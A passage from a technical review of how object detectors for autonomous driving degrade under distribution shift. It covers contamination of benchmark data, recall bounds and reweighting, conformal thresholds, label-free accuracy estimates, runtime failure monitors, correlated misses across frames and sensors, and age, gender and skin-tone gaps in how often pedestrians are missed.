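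RWDS gives better evidence, because Al-Emadi and colleagues trained every detector on the same satellite images. Grounding DINO and GLIP generally lost the smallest share of their scores. More recent work has raised scores further and made the tests harder. *LLMDet* (2025) trains an open-vocabulary detector with help from a language model and includes COCO-O among its tests. *Robust Onion* (2026) compares several such detectors, including GLEE, on noisy and pixelated images, and attributes much of GLEE's robustness to its very large backbone. *ODOV* (2026) changes both the classes and the visual domain, because moving a detector from indoor to outdoor scenes brings new objects as well as new lighting.

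*DINOv3* (2025) takes a different approach and reports the strongest COCO-O result among these recent papers. It uses an image model trained without labels on a vast collection of images. (The model is unrelated to the detector called DINO.) Its developers froze the model and trained only a small detector of 100 million parameters on top. This set a new record on COCO, where scores had almost stopped rising, and led by a wider margin on COCO-O. Because the frozen model was not trained on the detection data, its resistance to the shift must come largely from its original training.

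### Robust, or just familiar with the images?

All these results have two possible explanations. Training on a huge and varied collection of images may enable a detector to recognize a bicycle in any form, or the collection may already contain the kinds of cartoons, tattoos and snowy streets that are supposed to be new in the benchmark. Mao and colleagues warned that their own best results may have the second explanation, because the large models' training data may have included such images.

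The doubt is reasonable, because COCO-O came from web searches and GLIP's 27 million training examples also include web images. A few images may be in both. Even if none are, cartoons are not a distribution shift for a detector that has trained on thousands of them. Effective robustness compares such a detector with classic ones trained mainly on photographs, so it partly measures which detector's training data covered more.

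More backbone training data helped Faster R-CNN less on COUNTS than on COCO-O. On COUNTS, starting from a backbone trained on ImageNet-21K instead of the much smaller ImageNet-1K changed its scores in the six new domains by −0.2 to +0.8 points. A better training procedure on ImageNet-1K raised them by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On COCO-O, a similar change of backbone data raised its score from 16.4 to 18.7. Neither experiment settles the argument about GLIP or EVA, whose training used far more data and different methods.

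The flood images from RWDS provide the most informative comparison. DINO and GLIP, which had the same type of backbone, scored 30.8 and 30.7 on American floods after training on them. After training on Indian floods, DINO scored 4.3 on the American images and GLIP scored 11.9. GLIP's earlier training consisted largely of everyday photographs with text, which probably included few satellite views of flooded houses, so familiarity with the test images is unlikely to explain its advantage. Large-scale training seems to bring some real robustness, but not enough for this task, since GLIP still lost 61 percent of its score.

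Future tests could easily make the problem worse by running GLIP or Grounding DINO on COUNTS, which may contain images those detectors were trained on. COUNTS draws its images from public collections, including Flickr30K and Visual Genome. Both are also part of GoldG, which *LLMDet* lists among the training data of the two detectors.

A cleaner experiment would remove near-copies of the test images from the training data, then retrain the model and test it again. Retraining at that scale takes a lot of compute. It is easier to test the model on photographs taken after training. The training data can't contain copies of these photographs, though it may contain similar kinds of image.

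A detector that handles snow because it trained on a million snowy photographs still detects the pedestrian, so its familiarity with snow is not in itself a problem for a car maker. The risk is assuming that it will do equally well in conditions with few pictures on the web, such as an unlit road in sleet seen through a dirty windscreen. COCO-O can't test for this because Mao and colleagues could collect only images that people had already posted.

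### Places outside the sample

Real images from new conditions or places can show that a claim about a detector is false. If a developer says that a detector works in every town within its operational design domain, and recall collapses in one of them, the claim is false no matter how well the detector does in the others. It is much harder to show that the detector will work in a town where nobody has tested it.

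For that purpose, the sample size is the number of places. Suppose a developer measures recall in n cities chosen at random from all those where the car might drive, and the car then goes to another city chosen the same way. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the n + 1 cities is equally likely to have the lowest recall. The chance that the new city has lower recall than every tested one is therefore 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties and measurement error. This chance is one in five with four tested cities and one in 20 with 19.

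This calculation doesn't show how much worse the new city could be. When Al-Emadi and colleagues trained GLIP on three hurricanes and tested it on the fourth, its score fell by 25, 53, 75 or 66 percent, depending on which hurricane they held out. The loss on a fifth hurricane might well fall outside that range, and the average loss of 55 percent would be a poor guide to any single hurricane.

It also matters whether the cities were chosen at random. Developers tend to test where they have offices, permits and good roads, and those cities may resemble one another more than they resemble the next city. Reweighting the slices to match the new city's streets can help, but it assumes that dark streets there are like the dark streets already tested, and checking that requires images from the new city. Collecting 100,000 more images in the same four cities would make the four recall figures more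 precise, but the chance that a fifth city has lower recall than all four would still be one in five.

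## Estimating recall where there are no labels

A car's cameras record thousands of images on its first drive through a new city, but nobody can compute recall from them until annotators have drawn boxes around the objects. To manage without those boxes, some researchers reuse labelled data from other places, some set a cautious threshold in advance, and others look for signs of errors in the detector's output. Each method relies on an assumption about the new city that unlabelled images can't confirm.

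### How far recall could move

Suppose the detector's chance of finding a given object is the same in both cities, and only the mix of objects differs. Let r(x) be the chance of finding an object of type x, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of such objects in the old city and the new one. Then

new recall − old recall = sum over x of [Q(x) − P(x)] × r(x)

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is greatest if the detector finds every object of the types that became more common and none of the others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two mixes:

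TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

The largest possible fall has the same size, so recall can't move by more than TV in either direction.

In the earlier example, the share of far pedestrians rose from 20 to 50 percent, so TV is 0.3 and the bound on the fall in recall is 30 points. Recall fell by only 10.5 points. The bound is loose because it must also hold for a detector that finds every near pedestrian and no far ones. If the developer knows that recall is 95 percent for near pedestrians and 60 percent for far ones, the bound shrinks to 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60), or 10.5 points, which matches the observed drop.

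For whole images, the bound is usually useless. If any classifier flags a fraction a of the new images and a fraction b of the old ones, TV is at least a − b. The monitor in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* flagged 74 percent of COCO images with the mildest level of corruption and 5 percent of clean ones, so TV is at least 0.69. A detector with 80 percent recall on the clean images could therefore have recall as low as 11 percent on the mildly corrupted ones and still satisfy the bound. Day and night images are even easier to tell apart, so the bound is even looser for them.

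A coarser description of the objects makes TV smaller but makes the assumption behind the bound less likely to hold. If x records only whether a pedestrian is near or far, two cities may have similar mixes, even though a far pedestrian is harder to find on a dark street than in sunshine. Recording every pixel in x guarantees that the detector treats identical cases alike, but the cities will then share almost no images, so TV will be close to 1.

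### Reweighting labelled data

Importance weighting uses the same assumption to estimate recall instead of bounding it. Each labelled object from the old city gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so that objects count for more if they are more common in the new city. In the example, far pedestrians get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and near ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted recall is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.95 = 0.775, the correct figure for the new mix. With slices as simple as these, the method is the same as reweighting recall by slice. When there are no obvious slices, a developer can train a classifier to separate old images from new ones and derive the weights from its output.

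*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that only the features change and that P(Y|X) stays the same. Fog can break this assumption, as described earlier.

The two sets of data must also overlap. If the labelled data contain no snow, P(x) is zero for snowy scenes and no weight can make up for the missing evidence. Overlap that is merely thin causes trouble too. Suppose 1 percent of the labelled objects are in fog, compared with half of those in the new city. Each foggy object then has a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is

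n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for 1,000 labelled objects is about 40, because ten foggy objects carry half the total weight. This increases the margin of error around a recall of 80 percent from about 2.5 points to about 12, even if all 1,000 objects are independent.

In detection, the developer also doesn't know the mix of objects in the new city, because nobody has labelled them. Estimating the mix by counting the detector's boxes gives a biased answer. If half the pedestrians are far away, and the detector finds 60 percent of those and 95 percent of the near ones, far pedestrians make up only 39 percent of the pedestrians it finds. Weights based on that share would give a recall of 0.81 instead of 0.775. Dividing each slice's count by the recall measured for that slice in the old city corrects the bias, but only if that recall is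 the same in the new city, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

### A threshold with a limit on average misses

A developer can also start from the miss rate that the system can tolerate and look for a confidence threshold that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for this that needs no assumption about how the detector works. With a target miss rate of α, it goes as follows:

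1. Collect n labelled calibration images that the detector did not train on.
2. For each image and each possible threshold c, compute the share of the image's objects that the detector misses. An image without objects counts as zero.
3. Average these shares over the images to get the calibration miss rate, M(c).
4. Choose the highest threshold for which [n × M(c) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the next, unseen image and treats it as though the detector missed everything in it. With 500 images and a target of 7 percent, the condition becomes

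M(c) ≤ (0.07 × 501 − 1) / 500 = 0.068

so the threshold must keep the calibration miss rate at or below 6.8 percent. With 50 images the limit would be 5.1 percent. With fewer than 14, no threshold would qualify even if the detector missed nothing.

The method depends on misses never increasing as the threshold falls. This property lets the search stop at the first setting that meets the condition, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. A measure that also penalises false alarms can rise and fall as the threshold changes, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes this as common in object detection. Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees for such measures in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The basic version limits only misses, so it may choose a threshold so low that false alarms would make automatic braking unusable.

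The expected share of objects missed in the next image is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable. Images are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, as when they are drawn at random from one source.

The limit applies to an average, so the miss rate can be far higher for some groups of images. A detector that missed 2 percent of objects in nine images out of ten and 52 percent in the tenth would meet a 7 percent target exactly. The average also gives each image equal weight, however many objects it contains. If the detector finds the only person in one image and misses ten of the 20 people in another, the average miss rate per image is 25 percent, but the detector has missed 48 percent of the people.

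In driving footage, 500 consecutive frames are not exchangeable with a frame from next month, so a developer can treat each drive as one unit and use its average miss rate. With 30 drives, the calibration miss rate would then have to be at most 3.9 percent to meet the 7 percent target.

A shift removes the guarantee, because a foggy image isn't a random draw from a clear-weather source. For example, the threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days let through more misses at night. The expected miss rate after a shift can be as high as the target rate α plus the total variation distance between the original and shifted data. With a target of 7 percent and the distance of 0.69 for the corrupted COCO images, that limit is 76 percent.

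Both *Conformal Risk Control* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* extend the method to shifts. In the weighted version for a change in the images alone, each calibration image gets an importance weight w_i, and the next image gets its own weight w. The condition becomes

[sum of w_i × (miss rate in image i) + w] / [sum of w_i + w] ≤ α

This restores the average guarantee for the new mix of images if the weights are correct and P(Y|X) has not changed. But it can't make up for poor overlap between the calibration images and the new ones. Suppose five of the 500 calibration images are foggy and half the new images will be. The calibration weights add up to about 500, and a new foggy image has a weight of 50. Even if the detector missed nobody in calibration, the left-hand side would be 50/550, or 9 percent, so no threshold meets the 7 percent target for that image. The developer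 at least learns that there are too few labelled foggy images to support the claim.

Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object for which the detector proposes no adequate box. If the detector proposes no such box for 9 percent of the objects in an average image, the miss rate is still 9 percent with the threshold at zero. Meeting a 7 percent target would then require a better detector or another sensor.

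### Estimating a score from the detector's output

The simplest estimate that needs no labels from the new place is the detector's average confidence. Low scores suggest that the detector is doing badly, but a pedestrian without a box has no score and doesn't affect the average. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows mathematically that estimates of this type tend to be too high under distribution shift. The size of the error is closely related to the gap between the predicted and true labels. The paper's remedy is to compare the outputs with a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the detector's own labels.

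*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector's mAP tended to be high in environments where its boxes barely moved under dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the detector's internal features to zero. The researchers ran the detector once normally and once with dropout (15 percent of values for their main vehicle detector), then paired the boxes from the two runs and averaged their overlap.

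Yang and colleagues used ten labelled vehicle datasets to turn this stability into an estimate of mAP. They made 50 altered versions of a sample from each dataset, fitted a line from stability to mAP on the versions from nine datasets, and used it to predict mAP on the tenth. The average error was 2.25 points for vehicles, compared with 4.46 for the best competing method. For pedestrians it was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.42 of a method based on confidence scores. On CityPersons, where the detector's true mAP was only 11.8, the estimate was off by 6.3 points.

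*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents PCR, a method that estimates mAP without running the detector a second time. Most detectors draw many overlapping candidate boxes for an object, then discard all but the highest-scoring one. PCR measures how well each remaining box agrees with the discarded boxes around it, and how many of the candidates had high scores. mAP tends to be high when confident candidates cluster tightly, and low when the 
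clustered candidates have low scores, probably because there is no object there.

Yoo and colleagues also fitted the line on a wider range of altered images, using ten of the standard corruptions at five severities. The table gives the error in mAP points, averaged over ten vehicle datasets and four detectors. For comparison, the last row gives the error from ignoring the images and guessing that each dataset's mAP equals the average of the other nine.

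| Estimate | Line fitted on edited colours, sharpness and rotation | Line fitted on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average of the other nine datasets | 5.2 | 5.2 |

PCR beats the other two methods in both columns, but with the line fitted on corruptions it does slightly worse than the guess. (Its average error over both columns is 4.6 points, although the paper's text gives 5.03.) The corrupted images ranged in mAP from almost zero to about 40, while the unaltered test sets all lay between about 25 and 44. A straight line fitted over the wide range may fit poorly at the top.

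The guess would never reveal a collapse in a new city, which is what developers most need to know about, but these methods are also weak when a detector collapses. Yang and colleagues warn that box stability may fail when mAP is as low as 1 or 2 percent, because the detector misses so many objects that few boxes remain to compare. On the worst-scoring tenth of the images in each dataset, Yoo and colleagues found average errors of 13.1 points for PCR and 13.9 for box stability. Using a separate line for low-scoring datasets cut these errors to 5.6 and 6.7 points, but a developer would have to know that the detector was failing before choosing that line.

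A consistency check can also compare two detectors on the same unlabelled images. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) make nine copies of each image, with small changes to properties such as brightness, blur and noise. They run each detector on every copy and average the overlap between matched boxes. The detector with the more consistent boxes should be better.

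On 1,000 KITTI images, this score agreed with F1 about which of two detectors was better in 95 percent of cases. That figure covers only 130 images, because Manoharan and colleagues excluded those where either measure differed too little between the detectors. With a less strict cut-off, the score distinguished the detectors on about two-thirds of the images where F1 clearly differed, up from about a third, but agreement fell to 75 percent. Agreement was 73 percent for a weakly trained Faster R-CNN against a well-trained one, a comparison one might expect to be easy. Simpler signals did much worse, and average confidence agreed with F1 only 55 percent of the time.

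The theory behind the score also shows its limits. Suppose an image contains one object, and the detector finds it in each copy with probability p. Two copies then give the same result with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This agreement is 0.82 whether a detector finds the object 90 percent of the time or misses it 90 percent of the time. Manoharan and colleagues avoid the problem for images without boxes by giving them a score of zero. But if an image shows two pedestrians and the detector always finds the same one and misses the other, the boxes agree perfectly and the score is at its maximum.

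The same applies to box stability and PCR, which start from the boxes that the detector draws. They can predict mAP because the conditions that make boxes unstable, such as blur, usually also cause misses. A shift that adds missed people without disturbing the other boxes, as more children in the street might, could leave the estimate unchanged.

None of these three methods was built to estimate recall at the threshold a car uses. Labelling a small random sample is often a better use of effort. With 400 labelled people, each from a separate track, the margin of error around a recall of 80 percent is about four percentage points, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how boxes behave in the new city.

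### Unfamiliar images and missed people

A runtime monitor checks each image as it arrives, so that the system can respond to a warning by slowing down or handing control to a driver. Many monitors flag input that differs from the training data. They can therefore give a warning on an empty road under an orange sky, where the detector has missed nothing, and no warning when it misses a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van in a familiar scene on a clear day.

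Researchers commonly compare monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 percent. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* tested GRAM, a monitor that looks for unusual correlations in the detector's internal features, and reports an AUROC of 86 percent for separating heavily corrupted COCO images from clean ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) report that GRAM was hardly better than guessing, at 52.5 percent, for separating ordinary COCO images in which the detector missed people from those in which it didn't. The two tests used different versions of YOLO, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

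### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, KGFP, on the detector's actual misses. They call an image unsafe if the detector misses at least one person, with IoU and confidence thresholds both set to 0.5, and safe otherwise. Objects other than people don't count.

The monitor compares two descriptions of each image. One comes from the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8l, at three scales suited to small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a general image model trained on unlabelled images (a forerunner of DINOv3, not the detector of the same name). Attention layers combine the features from the three scales and add information from DINO's description. Two small networks then convert each description into a list of 64 numbers, which the monitor treats as a direction. A small angle between the two directions means the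 image is probably safe, and a large angle produces a warning.

Training adjusts only the added layers, so that safe images produce small angles and unsafe images produce large ones. Zimmermann and colleagues trained these layers on 90 percent of the 64,115 COCO training images with people and used the rest to set the warning threshold. YOLOv8l had already been trained on these images, so it probably misses fewer people in them than in new images, and the monitor may have had fewer failures to learn from.

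Zimmermann and colleagues expected this design to err on the side of caution, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If a strange image made either description nearly random, the angle between the two should be large and the monitor should give a warning.

They tested the monitor as a gate that rejects images that trigger a warning and accepts the rest. On 2,693 COCO validation images, YOLOv8l found 64.3 percent of people overall and 84.5 percent of those in the accepted images. With the same threshold, the gate raised recall much less on COCO-O. The table also shows a nearest-neighbour monitor, which rejects images whose features lie far from those of training images. All figures are person recall in percent.

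| Images | No gate | KGFP gate | Nearest-neighbour gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO validation | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
| Sketch | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| Painting | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 |
| Handmade | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Tattoo | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Weather | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| COCO-O average | 29.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

On COCO-O, KGFP leads the nearest-neighbour gate by an average of 1.4 points, but does worse than the gate on sketches and handmade objects. The detector missed about four-fifths of the people in the cartoons that KGFP accepted, so KGFP was mostly not as strict with strange images as expected. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85 percent for both ordinary and novel images, but its table contradicts this.

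The weather images are the most relevant to driving, but they are an odd test of a shift because the detector, even without a gate, found a larger share of the people in them than in ordinary COCO images. People in the weather photographs may be larger or less crowded.

Much of KGFP's advantage on COCO comes from its training labels, since the nearest-neighbour monitor was not trained on labels showing which images had misses. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description reached 69.1 percent, so the detector's own features also help. The angle matters less. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary small classifier, recall was 83.7 percent on COCO and still 34.2 percent on COCO-O.

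The all-or-nothing definition of "unsafe" may also let a monitor do quite well just by recognising crowds. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 90 percent of images with one person but in only 35 percent of images with ten. A count of the detector's boxes would be a useful baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

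### Recall and the share of images accepted

Zimmermann and colleagues report these results at a "5% false positive rate", where a false positive is a safe image that the gate rejects. They chose the threshold so that the gate rejected 5 percent of the safe images set aside for that purpose. This rate doesn't measure how many unsafe images the gate lets through, or how many images it rejects in total.

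Suppose 400 of 1,000 images are safe and 600 are unsafe. A gate with a 5 percent false positive rate rejects 20 of the safe images. If it also rejects 70 percent of the unsafe images, which is 420, it rejects 440 images in total, or 44 percent.

Recall on accepted images means little without the share of images accepted, because a very selective gate could reach KGFP's 84.5 percent by accepting only a few easy images, such as photographs of one person in full view. KGFP's figure does show that it selects well, since rejecting images at random would leave recall at about 64.3 percent on average.

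The published results give no share of images rejected, but they do set a minimum for the share of people in them. Let a be the share of all people who appear in accepted images. The detector found 84.5 percent of those people, and they can't outnumber the people it found in the whole set, so

0.845 × a ≤ 0.643

which makes a at most 0.76. The rejected images therefore contained at least 24 percent of the people. The true share must be higher unless the detector found nobody at all in the rejected images.

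The gate also doesn't find anyone the detector missed. If the system ignored the detector whenever the gate rejected an image, it would detect fewer people than it would without the gate. A later section gives the size of this drop for the monitor in SMIRK. The gate's benefit depends on what the car does when the gate rejects an image. Slowing down might be acceptable if the gate rejects one image in 50, but it would make the car nearly useless in traffic if the gate rejects one in three.

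Developers could show this trade-off by plotting recall on accepted images against the share of images accepted, for every threshold of the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues plot recall against the false positive rate, which doesn't count the unsafe images that the monitor rejects. For driving, the share of driving time accepted would be even more useful than the share of images, since a hundred warnings in a row on one foggy hill are easier to handle than a hundred scattered over an hour.

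### Monitoring for degraded images

The monitor in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, by contrast, measures how far an image has departed from clean conditions, whether or not the detector still works. It is trained without information about which images led to misses. Tesla's degradation detection system, covered in the section on road evidence, addresses a similar problem in production cars.

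This monitor is a small network attached to the detector's internal features. During training, it learns to place different photographs close together if they have the same damage, for instance blur followed by noise, and to keep photographs with different damage apart. The resulting map, called the "degradation manifold", is arranged by type of damage instead of by what the picture shows. The warning score is an image's distance from the average position of clean images, which represents normal conditions. With YOLOv10-m, the monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds to a detector run of 4.87 milliseconds. KGFP is much slower because it has to run DINO as well as the detector.

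The monitor's AUROC for separating corrupted COCO images from clean ones rose from 88.6 percent at the mildest severity to 97.1 percent at the strongest. But to catch 95 percent of the mildly corrupted images, it would also have to flag 57 percent of the clean ones.

Real weather was harder. For heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog in three driving datasets, AUROC ranged from 64 to 97 percent, and training with artificial weather improved it in every case. In light snow, AUROC was 51 percent without such training, about the same as guessing, and 81 percent with it. Light snow may not matter much if it barely lowers the detector's recall, but these results don't include recall.

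The paper compares the warning scores with losses in mAP, using 24 kinds of damage at five severities. Damage that was easier for the monitor to recognise generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because the monitor could recognise many kinds of damage almost perfectly whether they reduced the detector's accuracy a little or a lot. A high score therefore indicates that something is wrong with the image but is a poor guide to how much accuracy the detector has lost. Both correlations compare whole sets of images, so they don't show whether the monitor can pick out the images in which the detector misses someone.

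A developer could run both monitors, since they cover different failures. The degradation monitor could warn of fog on an empty road before any pedestrian appears, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a van on a clear day involves no degradation for it to detect. KGFP's training included misses of that kind. However, if the system acts on a warning from either monitor, it will reject at least as many images as it would with one alone, so the developer would need to measure the share of images accepted when both are running.

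## Which missed objects matter to the system that uses the detector

A car acts on a sequence of frames. If its detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, the car reacts a fraction of a second late, but if the detector keeps missing her until the car reaches her, the car may hit her. Recall doesn't measure whether misses are consecutive, so it can't distinguish these cases.

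Suppose a detector has 93 percent recall for pedestrians in each frame, so it misses 7 percent of them, and the car will brake too late if the detector misses the same person in five frames in a row. (SMIRK, the braking system covered in a later section, also has a five-frame requirement.) At that recall, the chance of missing all five depends on how correlated the misses are across frames. If they are independent, the chance is 0.07⁵, or about 2 in a million. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a given person either in all five frames or in none, the chance is 7 percent.

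Real detectors fall between these extremes. A simple model adds one number, q, the chance that another miss follows a miss. If m is the miss rate per frame, then

chance of missing five frames in a row = m × q⁴

and a run of misses lasts 1/(1 − q) frames on average. The table uses invented figures.

| Condition | m | q | Average run | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7% | 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.4% |
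| Fog, short runs | 14% | 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.9% |
| Fog, long runs | 14% | 0.9 | 10 frames | 9.2% |

Recall falls by seven points in both fog conditions. The chance of missing an object five frames in a row doubles when misses come in short runs and becomes 21 times as high when they come in long runs.

Fog and darkness probably lengthen runs of misses because they persist from frame to frame. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector is likely to repeat its errors on the same object in the same surroundings. Other misses are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases where an object's score dips for one frame and then recovers. A shift could add brief misses too, for instance if falling snow hides a person in one frame but not the next.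 Developers therefore need to measure run lengths in each condition. The safety argument by Salay and colleagues allows for these differences by letting the formula that links single-frame errors to hazardous sequences vary between conditions.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, separately varied the detection rate and how long objects went undetected. They connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator and deleted objects from its input, using a two-state model like the one above. The car had to follow another vehicle and stop behind it at a red light. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions up to about 75 percent, but not beyond that. The longest undetected interval mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if these intervals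 were short enough. The 75 percent figure comes from one scenario and one version of Apollo, so it can't serve as a target for other cars.

### What tracking can recover

Tracking software can retain an object while the detector misses it. Motro and Ghosh describe a car in KITTI that the detector lost for three frames. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 99.9 percent. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5 percent, that probability falls to 11 percent after the third miss, because three in a row would be very unlikely for a real car. If it assumes that misses persist, the probability is still 87.5 percent. This assumption improved tracking with all three detectors they tested, though it presumably also makes a tracker slower to drop objects that have gone.

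Tracking can't recover a pedestrian whom the detector has never found, and it can delay the first report of one. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, passed an object to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, only after tracking it for four frames in a row. If that takes four straight detections and misses are independent, the average wait at a recall of r is

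(1 − r⁴) / [r⁴ × (1 − r)] frames

If the system needs four consecutive detections to confirm an object, and misses are independent between frames, confirmation takes an average of 4.8 frames at 93 percent recall and 16.8 frames at 60 percent. At 20 frames a second, the lower recall delays confirmation by 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about eight metres.

Scattered misses can therefore do more harm than clustered ones when the software needs an unbroken track. In a related test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a simulated detector found a jaywalker in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated him as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, the software could no longer estimate his speed, and the car didn't brake. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the car failed even with perfect perception, so better recall would not have helped.

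Movement in the video can also reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves between frames, to check whether detections of a pedestrian are consistent over time. In controlled tests with ground truth boxes, the metric identified misses accurately with few false alarms. Results were also promising without ground truth, which isn't available to a car on the road.

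### When a second sensor fails too

Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 7 percent of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either finds someone. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.49 percent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With ρ = 0.6, this is 4.4 percent, so the second sensor removes little more than a third of the misses.

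The value of 0.6 comes from Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic's *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (2021). They trained pairs of image classifiers with different training data, designs and starting weights, and the errors of even the most dissimilar pairs had a correlation close to 0.60. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but didn't make the errors independent. The datasets were small academic ones, including handwritten characters, so the correlation between the errors of a real camera and radar could be quite different.

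The correlation also determines how much testing a developer can save by using two sensors. Showing that a single detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent pedestrians without a miss, as calculated earlier. For two independent sensors to reach the same rate together, each would need a miss rate below one in 100, which takes about 370 pedestrians per sensor to show by the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues. But if the correlation is 0.6, two sensors that each miss one in 100 will both miss about 60 pedestrians in 10,000.

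Whether the sensors fail together depends on the cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar (laser scanning) and radar. Fog degrades the camera image and scatters the lidar's light, while radar works well in bad weather and hardly depends on lighting. A lidar may therefore detect many of the objects a camera misses at night, but fewer of those it misses in fog. Possenti and colleagues note that nobody has systematically catalogued how simultaneous faults of different kinds interact. Their software can inject 94 kinds of fault into recorded data, which would let developers measure how often two sensors miss the same person.

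Combining sensors in one detector doesn't guarantee higher recall either. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. Two lidar-only systems found 67 and 70 percent of cars. BEVFusion, which uses camera and lidar, found 60 percent but reported fewer than a tenth as many false cars. All three used a score threshold of 0.1, which means something different for each detector, so BEVFusion might well match the others' recall at a lower threshold.

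### Distance and occlusion

A detector's misses are concentrated among people who appear small in the image or are partly hidden. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found this by sorting 148 misses by hand, and the figures for distance and occlusion in earlier sections show the same pattern in newer detectors. Missing a small person and missing a hidden one carry different risks. A distant pedestrian grows in the image as the car approaches, so the detector gets more chances, but a person hidden behind a van may come into view only when the car is very close.

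The braking that a car needs shows the difference. For a car at speed v, a stationary person at distance R and a reaction time t, the model used by Kaul and colleagues gives

required braking = v² / [2 × (R − v × t)]

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop for someone 80 metres ahead by braking gently, at 2 m/s², even if its detector misses them for the first two seconds. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car needs to brake at 8.9 m/s² even when the detector finds the child at once. Missing the child for just 0.2 seconds raises this to 12 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit for emergency braking.

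### Which people the detector misses

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues tested four general detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 43.9 percent for children and 23.8 percent for adults.

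Detectors differ widely around this average. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 percent of adults and 26.1 percent of children, while PRNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 44.7 and 61.3 percent. A developer who compared only the gaps between adults and children would choose PRNet, which has the smaller gap, even though a child would be much safer with Faster R-CNN.

All groups had higher miss rates at night.

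| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap in miss rate between children and adults grew from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night, but it narrowed for three of the eight detectors. Judging from the published percentages, the night images contained only 71 children, so the margin of error for their miss rate is about 11 points. The gap at night is clearly real, but the three-point change could easily be chance. The evidence of a change at night is stronger for gender. Detectors missed male and female pedestrians about equally often by day, but at night all eight missed more of the female pedestrians, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The average differences by skin tone, which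 Li and colleagues could measure only in BDD100K, were not significant by day or night.

Averaged over the eight pedestrian detectors, the age gap was 21.3 points without rain and 21.6 points with it. Li and colleagues also suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of them no longer showed a significant age gap in rainy images. But the loss of significance probably reflects the small sample, since those images seem to have contained only 20 children.

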